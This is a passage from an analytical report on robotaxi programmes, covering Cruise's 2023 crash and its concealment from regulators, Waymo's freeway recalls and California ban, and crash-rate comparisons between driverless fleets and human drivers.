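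Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day, but the DMV waited ten days for its copy, and the CPUC received one on 19 October. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show it to a CPUC analyst the day after the crash, but the analyst denied receiving the offer. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the company showed journalists a video that stopped before the car hit the woman.

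Cruise kept its cars running after the crash. When engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer replied that the data did not justify it. They also closed the crisis team's online meeting room less than 24 hours after the crash.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Earlier that day, Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts. Cruise soon halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, GM replaced most of the senior managers, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

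Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone, but it had not interviewed the regulators, and both Cruise and GM were its clients. Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

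In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which made an innocent explanation harder to defend. It agreed to pay $500,000, two months after NHTSA had imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Carscoops had reported in January that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, was also looking into the matter.

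California's penalty was smaller still. Liedtke (2023) reported in *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* that Cruise faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million, but the company settled with the CPUC for $112,500. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. Losing permission to operate was far more costly than these payments, which were small beside the more than $10 billion that GM had put into the company.

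### Whether haste caused the San Francisco injuries

The Nissan's driver started the sequence, and Cruise's haste played no part in that. Haste could have contributed to the second impact if more development time would have produced software that slowed down for people in crosswalks. Cruise is most clearly responsible for the dragging, since its car had already stopped.

A safety driver would almost certainly have prevented the dragging, but every driverless service gives up that protection at some point, so this doesn't prove that Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon. By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one injury per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million, so the crash alone cannot show whether the cars were ready.

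It is unclear whether a slower company would have found the flaw in time. Cruise had a software update ready within about a month of the crash, which suggests that the flaw was quick to fix once engineers knew about it. But some of its staff described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical", so they might not have tested for it even with another year. Koopman disagrees with that description, saying that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. If he is right, Cruise needed extra months less than it needed people who would look for such cases and had the authority to delay a launch when they found one.

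The fleet's growth also mattered because more cars drive more miles and encounter rare situations sooner. A smaller fleet running the same software would have been no safer per mile, but its engineers would have had more time to learn from minor incidents before a serious one. The DMV's cut to the fleet in August gave them some of that time, but only six weeks.

Uber said it dropped a safeguard because it needed to expand, but there is no document in which Cruise says this. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent also excluded Cruise's safety practices from their work. It is plausible that haste contributed to the San Francisco injuries, but the evidence for this is Koopman's engineering judgement and what former employees told a journalist.

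### Crash, concealment or cost

GM kept Cruise going for more than a year after the suspension. Cruise returned to public roads in 2024 with safety drivers, but it never resumed driverless rides. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development and move the technology into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year.

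GM did not blame the crash in its statement, but the crash had strengthened both reasons it gave. Cruise needed more time and money because it had to regain its permits and rebuild its management. The market had become more competitive partly because rivals had 14 months to expand while Cruise offered no paid driverless rides. Still, a carmaker can lose patience without such a crash, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they closed Argo AI, their joint robotaxi developer, in 2022.

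The effects of the crash and the concealment are harder to separate. Koopman suggests that the DMV suspended Cruise more because it felt duped than because of the crash. The DMV's response to the fire-truck collision in August supports him, since it reduced the fleet but left the permit in place. But the later crash, in which a car dragged a badly injured woman along a street, was much worse, and the DMV also called the cars unsafe. Full disclosure on 3 October might well have brought a suspension sooner. Cruise would probably have recovered faster, though, because it would have had to fix a defect but not also regain regulators' trust.

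Haste may have contributed to the concealment, since a company about to launch in several cities has more reason than most to play down a crash and keep its cars running. Quinn Emanuel instead attributed it to the leadership's fixation on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact and left out the Nissan. Both motives could have played a part, and the public record does not show which was stronger.

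Cruise's crash and the company's handling of it did more to end Cruise than the Tempe crash did to end Uber's unit. Cruise lost its permit, its fares and most of its leaders within three months, while GM was still promising expansion. Uber's unit had no fares to lose, and it attracted $1 billion in new funding in the year after it returned to the road.

The losses at Cruise fell mostly on GM, which had bought the company in 2016 at a valuation of $1 billion, when it was three years old and had about 40 engineers. Moving quickly paid very well for Cruise's founders and early backers, who received cash and GM shares seven years before the crash. The accident could reduce their gains only by lowering the value of any shares they had kept.

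## How speed and outcomes compare across programmes

Uber and Cruise both hurried, and their programmes closed. But some slower programmes closed too, so we can't tell from these two failures whether haste was the reason. A fair test would also include slower companies and companies that hurried and survived.

A list of contenders made today would favour the companies people still remember. Fortune's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018) gives a Bloomberg ranking from May of that year, when nobody knew who would last. It put Waymo and GM's Cruise in the lead, Zoox close behind, and Ford with its partner Argo AI further back. Brian Collie of the Boston Consulting Group thought the order mattered because "being there first establishes consumer trust", and he expected only a few companies to stay in the business.

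The table below covers those four programmes and six others. Aurora and TuSimple developed self-driving trucks, and Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. Among the survivors, Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides in June 2025, with human supervision, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) describes Aurora's truck tests in Texas, and InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) described Amazon's Zoox as "up and running" in June.

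| Programme | Start | First driverless operation | First paid driverless service | Best-known serious incident | Status in late 2026 | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | One ride in 2015; regular tests from 2017 | October 2020, Phoenix | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Largest US service; off freeways | Meyer; Waymo; Paoletto |
| Cruise | 2013 | December 2020, San Francisco | June 2022, San Francisco | Dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | Closed, December 2024 | Cruise; CPUC; GM |
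| Uber | 2015 | None | None | Killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Passed to Aurora, December 2020 | NTSB; Uber |
| Tesla | 2014, as driver assistance | January 2026, Austin | 2026, Austin | Fatal crash with driver assistance on, 2018 | Growing, mostly in Texas and Florida | Tesla; Fortune; Kothari |
| Zoox | 2014 | February 2023, California | Public rides from September 2025, free at launch | Las Vegas collision and recall, 2025 | Running | Zoox; InsideEVs |
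| Argo AI | 2016 | May 2022, Miami and Austin | None | None | Closed, October 2022 | Argo AI; Ford |
| Apple | 2014 | None | None | None | Cancelled, February 2024 | Press reports |
| Aurora | 2017 | Spring 2025, Texas (trucks) | Spring 2025, Texas (freight) | None | Running | Aurora; ABC7 News |
| TuSimple | 2015 | December 2021, Arizona (truck) | No regular service | Truck hit a barrier, April 2022 | Left US trucking from December 2023 | TuSimple |
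| Apollo Go | 2013 | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | Cars stalled across Wuhan, March 2026 | Running | Baidu; press reports |

Nearly all of the ten programmes took much longer than planned, and five still run. In May 2018 Waymo expected to charge for driverless rides in Phoenix by the end of the year, but it didn't open its driverless service to the public until October 2020. GM was aiming for late 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't begin charging until June 2022. Zoox planned to have a car ready for passengers in 2020 and opened to the public in 2025. Ford planned to have Argo's technology on the road in 2021, but Argo closed in 2022.

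Those delays ran from about two years to five, so a company that skipped a six-month safety step to protect its lead could not predict that lead to within a year. Six months might still have decided a close contest, but the gaps between these companies were larger. Cruise got a California permit for paid driverless rides 14 months before Waymo, and Zoox was years behind both.

### The case for caution

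Waymo is the best evidence that caution won, because it outlasted both Uber and Cruise. It also had fewer collisions from early on. In California in 2017, its test cars had three in more than 350,000 miles, while GM's had 22 in 132,000, according to Fortune. GM's rate was about 19 times as high. However, most of GM's collisions were minor and not the fault of its cars, and GM's president attributed the difference to San Francisco's busy streets.

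TuSimple followed the same pattern. It ran a truck with nobody aboard in December 2021. Four months later, another of its trucks, with a safety driver inside, swerved across an Arizona highway and hit a barrier. The company began closing its American business at the end of 2023. But the crash was only one of its problems, because it had also gone through a boardroom fight and federal investigations into its ties with a Chinese company.

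Apple and Argo AI moved slowly and still failed. Apple worked on a car for ten years without carrying a member of the public, then gave up. Argo did not remove the safety driver until May 2022, had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, and closed five months later. Some large carmakers were also openly patient in 2018. A Hyundai executive told Bloomberg, "We take very conservative steps", and the head of Toyota's research institute refused to name a date. Neither company now has a robotaxi service close to the size of Waymo's. Caution did little for companies that had not yet built a working service, though it may protect a service that already works.

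Waymo's early start also gave it time to be careful, but it has since become a fast mover. It offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News, and in 15 metropolitan areas a year later. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report summarised in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

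These plans may slip too. Waymo's fleet was still just under 4,500 vehicles in November, and in 2018 the company announced a deal for 20,000 Jaguars. But if Waymo is trying to grow fivefold in 14 months, its record up to 2025 is a poor guide to how well caution is working for it now.

### Waymo's trouble on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and was the first company to offer them without a driver, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides within days. SFist (2026) reported that the company had just suspended all service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into floodwater. It had already issued a recall over flooding two weeks earlier.

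In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because their software could send them into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo began restoring freeway rides at the end of July.

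The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic.

The DMV's freeway ban, which followed on 11 November, applies to driverless testing as well as to the passenger service, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo's own nationwide pause affected five of its 13 operating areas by the count in Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. (Other reports count 15 areas.)

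Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had corrected the software before filing the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix at the end of November, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but the repetition is still worrying. The company paused, recalled the software and resumed after about ten weeks, yet its cars entered closed lanes at least 11 times in under six weeks that autumn. Either its tests failed to show that the repair was inadequate, which would be an ordinary engineering mistake, or it resumed knowing that some risk remained, which would be a safety shortcut. No public document shows which it was, and nothing comparable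 to the NTSB's report on Uber exists for these incidents.

Other faults had reached public roads before Waymo corrected them. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that cars failed to recognise school buses and could not cope when a blackout in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. A bigger fleet in more cities will meet unusual situations like these more often, even if the software is no worse per mile.

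Waymo kept most of its California business during the first freeway pause. State regulator figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that weekly rides fell 13%, from a peak of 330,400 in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August. They then rose to a record of about 357,000 in September. The 13% drop is only a rough estimate of the effect of such a restriction, because some of the dip may have been seasonal and freeway access was already returning in August.

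### A partial ban and a full suspension

Cruise's suspension in 2023 was much broader.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A car dragged a badly injured pedestrian | Cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes; no collisions or injuries |
| The DMV's complaint | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | An "imminent hazard" on freeways |
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California's freeways |
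| What the company stopped elsewhere | All driverless operation | Freeway rides |
| What could continue in California | Testing with safety drivers | Driverless rides on city streets; freeway tests with a specialist in the car |

Waymo's conduct was less serious than Cruise's, since nobody was hurt and the DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. But the DMV had also gained the power to impose partial restrictions by then, so the milder penalty does not prove that the DMV trusts Waymo more than it trusted Cruise.

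The ban has no end date. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it will remain in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto adds that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

Partial bans change the incentive to hurry in two ways. They make shortcuts more tempting, because a company that expects to lose only 13% of its rides has much less to fear than one that could lose all its income after an accident, as the worked example assumed. But they also give regulators a milder penalty that they can use sooner. The DMV acted here before anyone was hurt, and it might have hesitated if its only choice had been to shut down the largest robotaxi service in the country. The second effect seems more important so far, but that could change if companies begin to treat such bans as a normal part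 of expanding.

### The pioneer's lead

Waymo's record also supports the view that the first mover wins. It began in 2009 and received California's first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018 (Hawkins, 2018). It is both a pioneer and an early leader in Golder and Tellis's terms, because it was among the first to sell driverless rides and was the largest American provider when demand took off.

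Cruise ran cars without a driver in San Francisco more than a year before Waymo did, and it was also the first to charge riders there. If being first in the local market had created a lasting advantage, Cruise should have had it. But Cruise lost its permit, so its riders could not keep using it, and we never saw whether its local lead would have held against Waymo.

Being first with freeway rides has so far brought Waymo both publicity and the first freeway ban. Its rivals now know that California will act on problems with closed lanes even when nobody is hurt, and they can test for those problems before launching. In the waiting models described earlier, being able to learn from the leader's experience in this way makes following more attractive.

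Baidu's Apollo Go started late but grew very large. Baidu began its research four years after Google, and by the end of October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. Apollo Go did not have to take customers from Waymo, which does not operate in mainland China, so its success shows only that one company's lead in one country does not keep later entrants from succeeding in others.

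In August 2025, an Apollo Go car fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. At the end of March 2026, a system failure left many of the company's cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan, and the authorities reportedly froze new permits for the whole Chinese industry the following month. An industry-wide freeze also holds back careful rivals, unlike California's order, which applies only to Waymo.

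Uber's position suggests that losing the technology race can be less damaging than executives assume. The company no longer develops self-driving cars, but it sells Waymo's rides through its app in Austin and Atlanta and has signed up many other partners (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Uber already had customers, so a company with only its software could not count on the same opportunity. But if a company can lose the race and still have a role in the market, executives who assume that losing would leave them with nothing are overestimating the benefit of speed.

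### Owners who could wait

Argo AI and Apple are the strongest cases for the patient-money explanation. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, and Apple decided to spend its money elsewhere. No crash forced either programme out. Zoox came close to ending the same way. In 2018 it had raised more than $280 million but still needed more to finish its car, at a time when a new model could cost $1 billion. Amazon bought it two years later, and it is still running.

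A company needs patience because no robotaxi operator appears to make a profit yet once all costs are counted. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Both figures include other businesses, so Waymo's own loss could be much smaller. Baidu and another Chinese operator, Pony.ai, have said that their cars cover their running costs in a single city, but those costs exclude developing the technology.

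Empty driving is one reason. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas. Waymo's remote staff also had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides. Both costs should fall as the service matures, but expanding quickly can increase empty driving, as it may have done that summer.

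Investors are paying for Waymo's expected growth. The $126 billion valuation in Hong's title comes to about $28 million per car in its fleet. Waymo has also arranged $5 billion in loans to pay for its expansion. Lenders expect repayment on a schedule, so they may be less patient than Alphabet.

Money alone does not explain who survived. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, closed its programme, and GM spent heavily on Cruise before giving up. Patience is easy to identify in hindsight, because any owner that keeps paying looks patient.

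One way to avoid this problem is to sort the programmes by something people could have known in advance, such as whether a large technology company owned them. Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu and Apple owned four of the ten, and three of those survived, compared with two of the other six. If the five survivors had been picked at random, they would have included at least three of those four about 26% of the time. If the group also includes programmes owned by profitable carmakers, it gains Cruise, Argo and Tesla, and its survival rate falls to four in seven. It is plausible that programmes with rich owners were more likely to survive, but ten programmes are too few to establish that.

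Funding also makes it harder to judge whether caution helped, because Waymo had plenty of money as well as time. A direct test would be a poorly funded company that moved slowly for years and survived. Aurora comes closest, since it had no rich parent company and waited until 2025 to run trucks without a driver. But driving trucks between Texan cities is a different business from carrying passengers around San Francisco, so Aurora is only weak evidence for caution.

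### Tesla and the case for speed

Tesla is a good example for the view that speed was rewarded. It began selling driver assistance about a decade before its first robotaxi ride, and investors rewarded it almost at once. Fortune reported that Tesla's valuation soared in 2016 after an analyst at Morgan Stanley, which was also Tesla's lead underwriter, speculated that its electric cars would lead to a self-driving fleet. GM's shares also rose, by 20% in the year after it announced that its plant for driverless cars was running. Investors placed a high value on convincing promises long before any company had a service.

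Tesla's early speed also carried less risk to the company. Its software left a human responsible for watching the road, so although people died in crashes, Tesla did not lose a robotaxi permit or have to stop selling cars. In the terms of the worked example, its income did not depend on avoiding every serious accident. This helps explain why moving fast could benefit Tesla but not Cruise.

Tesla entered the driverless race late. Its first robotaxi rides, in June 2025, used 10 to 12 supervised cars. It reported more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car by late July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Robotaxi Tracker, a community project, estimates that Tesla had more than 1,300 cars by December.

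Waymo argues that a company cannot turn driver assistance into full autonomy by improving it step by step. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called this approach a "false summit" in August 2026. Tesla's growth since then counts against the strongest version of Waymo's argument, because Tesla's cars now carry people with no supervisor on board, though how safely they do so is a separate question.

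In October Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to a chart of driverless miles in Austin by saying that the competition with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) checked the numbers behind the chart in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

| Driverless miles per week | Tesla | Waymo | Larger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 438,000 (week ending 18 October) | 406,000 (average, April to June) | Tesla, by 8% |
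| All US markets | 558,000 (best week) | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | Waymo, by a factor of seven |

The Austin comparison uses Tesla's latest week but Waymo's spring average, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Tesla's figure had grown by 30% in one week, and Waymo's may also have grown since June. Waymo drove more miles per week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did in the whole country.

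Miles are also a weak measure of success, and paid rides would be a better one, because a company can add miles by sending out empty cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, and the chart does not show the equivalent share for Tesla.

Even with these reservations, Austin is evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage. Waymo opened there in March 2025, three months before Tesla's supervised service, and had more than 300 cars in the city by September 2026. A rival still reached roughly the same weekly mileage in about 16 months. If that can happen in other cities, Waymo's lead is worth less than its investors seem to think, and any shortcut another company took to get ahead of Waymo was worth less too.

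On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. If the total excludes supervised driving, Tesla must have driven about nine million of those miles in the 13 weeks after its September announcement. Its best week by late October was 558,000 miles, so it would have needed to average more than 800,000 a week from then on. That is possible at the rate it was growing, but a total that includes supervised miles would fit the earlier figures more easily.

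Tesla also runs the vast majority of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which regulate them more lightly than California, where Waymo has its two largest fleets. Tesla's faster start may therefore be due as much to its choice of states as to its technology.

Tesla kept human supervisors in its robotaxis for about seven months before it began to remove them, and it has expanded quickly since. That makes it a fast mover, but none of this shows that it gained by taking safety shortcuts. Showing that it took them would require the kind of internal evidence that investigators obtained from Uber.

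The race is also far from over. Tesla's shareholders have tied part of Elon Musk's pay to having a million robotaxis in operation, more than 700 times its current fleet. The company plans to start carrying passengers in Miami on 10 December in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo already has about 200 cars there.

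## What crash records and public opinion show

Crash records may show whether the faster companies had less safe cars, which we can't tell from the fates of the ten programmes. Since 2021 the federal regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not the miles those cars drive. Waymo is the only company that publishes detailed driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so it is the only one with a reliable public crash rate.

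### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

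Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, regardless of who was at fault. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have been in about 1,020.

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They raised the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense streets have more crashes per mile.

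The result does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. A comparison with outside research shows that the weighting by district matters more.

### What outsiders have checked

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 977 incidents that companies reported between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in only 22% of the remaining 736.

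Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about equal to that of human drivers, though it had only two crashes there.

The two human benchmarks also disagree most in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its benchmark for injury crashes almost matches the IIHS rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it is 4.6 per million miles, compared with 1.3 for the IIHS. The IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy districts its cars use. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but it depends on a model of how risk varies between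 streets. If we use the IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction falls from 82% to about 71%.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have fewer people to injure. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. That estimate concerns the severity of crashes, so we can't simply take 42% off Waymo's advantage. Waymo also has a good reply. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

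The outside check, by Teoh and colleagues, relied on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions, and its data cover less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest comparison. They warn that beating the average human driver does not make a car safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted people. Both comparisons exclude freeways, so neither covers the closed-lane incidents that led to California's ban.

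Even so, only a very large error would reverse the result. On ordinary city streets, Waymo's cars have almost certainly been in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

### Why raw crash counts mislead

A company that drives ten times as far as another will usually report more crashes, even if its cars are safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles driven is necessary but not enough, because the roads and driving conditions must also match.

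The reporting rules changed too, in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. NHTSA then set a minimum level of property damage for reporting, so a later fall in reports may reflect only the new rule.

Jang found two problems in the federal data that could mislead even a careful reader. One is in the field that records who was driving. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only "none" as driverless would find 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024, 455 of them Waymo's, and would conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

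Towing can also be misleading, though researchers often use it as a sign of a serious crash. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. Damage doesn't explain the difference, because the automated car was usually hit while standing still. Companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't drive itself away, and a broken sensor is enough to stop it from driving.

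Companies can also hide parts of their reports. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the written descriptions, and some companies blacked out the entire text.

### Cruise before its suspension

After its first million driverless miles, Cruise announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* later raised the figure to 65%. The figure rose because Cruise used a new human benchmark, not because its cars drove better. A University of Michigan study supported by Cruise and GM had estimated that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles, according to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*.

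A 65% reduction from that benchmark implies about 23 crashes per million miles for Cruise. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used a much lower benchmark. They calculated from Uber's reports to the state that its human drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020. Cruise's rate would be almost 50% higher than that.

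Neither benchmark is reliable for small bumps. Uber's drivers may not tell the company about every scrape, which would make its rate too low. Chen and Shladover think the Michigan study may have counted some crashes twice, which would make its rate too high.

Chen and Shladover also calculated driverless rates from regulators' data.

| San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
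|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, unpaid driverless rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

This makes Cruise look about four times as crash-prone as Waymo, but Cruise's mileage figure is suspect. The Cruise rows add up to 0.73 million miles by August 2023, while the company said it had passed one million early that year and five million by October. If the crash reports covered driving that the mileage reports left out, Cruise's true rate was lower. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small for firm conclusions.

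We can make a rough check with the IIHS data. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over five million miles, that is about eight crashes per million miles. By the same definition, Waymo's 2023 rate in San Francisco was 2.4 per million, based on only six crashes. The difference is probably too large to be chance.

It is harder to say whether Cruise was worse than human drivers. The IIHS rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area was 2.7 per million miles in 2023, a third of Cruise's. But that average includes the suburbs, and Cruise drove mainly in the city. If the human rate on the streets Cruise used was as far above the regional average as Waymo's benchmark implies, Cruise had roughly the same rate as human drivers.

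Cruise, the faster of the two companies in San Francisco, was probably also the less safe, though the evidence is only suggestive. It was certainly expanding quickly. Cruise's *One million driverless miles* reports that the company's latest 100,000 miles took a seventh as long as its first 100,000.

A company can grow rapidly without raising its crash rate. Waymo drove about nine million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, while its injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles in the IIHS data. Rapid growth is much more dangerous before a company's cars are good than after.

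### Tesla's robotaxis and supervised cars

Tesla reported 24 driverless robotaxi crashes over almost two million miles through September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Motorhead is a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, and the article's title overstates what these numbers show. Nine of the crashes happened by the end of July, over about 380,000 driverless miles, a rate of 24 per million. The other 15 happened over roughly the next 1.6 million miles, or about nine per million. The rate therefore seems to have fallen, although Tesla supplied the mileage and some crash reports may arrive late.

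Tesla's rate of nine crashes per million miles is not comparable with Waymo's 0.67, which counts only injury crashes. At least one of Tesla's driverless crashes sent someone to hospital. Tesla's sample is so small that one more injury crash would add 0.5 per million miles, about three-quarters of Waymo's rate, so it is too early to say whether Tesla's robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's.

Motorhead found five crashes in Tesla's reports in which a remote employee was driving the robotaxi, three of them since Tesla began removing its supervisors. In most of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the roughly 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote employee driving at the time of a crash.

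Tesla's driver-assistance systems have a separate and much longer record. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving them in July 2026, its highest monthly total, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four of those crashes killed a total of seven people. In its reports on those four, Tesla redacted the crash description, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road.

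These numbers are troubling, but they are totals, not crash rates. They can rise because more people use the software, or because people use it more in cities, where driving is harder. They also depend on how alert the human drivers were, so they are poor evidence about the software alone, as are test miles with a safety driver.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 238 million miles (three divided by that rate, using the rule from the start of the report) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none.

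No company was close to that distance when it expanded.

| Company and date | Driverless miles so far | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | None | 0 |
| Waymo, January 2023, before it opened in Los Angeles | 1 million | 0.01 |
| Cruise, October 2023, while planning launches in new cities | Just over 5 million | 0.06 |
| Waymo, end of 2024, before it opened in Austin | 50 million | 0.6 |
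| Waymo, June 2026 | 271 million | 3.4 |
| Tesla, September 2026, while expanding | Almost 2 million | 0.03 |

(The January 2023 figure comes from Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023).) If Cruise's cars had been exactly as deadly as human drivers, they would still have had a 94% chance of reaching five million miles without a death, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that they were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

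Waymo has now passed 238 million miles, but the calculation treats that distance as sufficient proof only if there were no deaths at all, including in crashes another driver caused. One death would raise the required distance to about 376 million miles. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It counts only about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so very few can have been fatal.

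The national rate is also an imperfect standard for city driving. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. By that measure, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The rate is higher than the national 1.26 partly because it counts vehicles, not deaths, and a single death can involve more than one vehicle.

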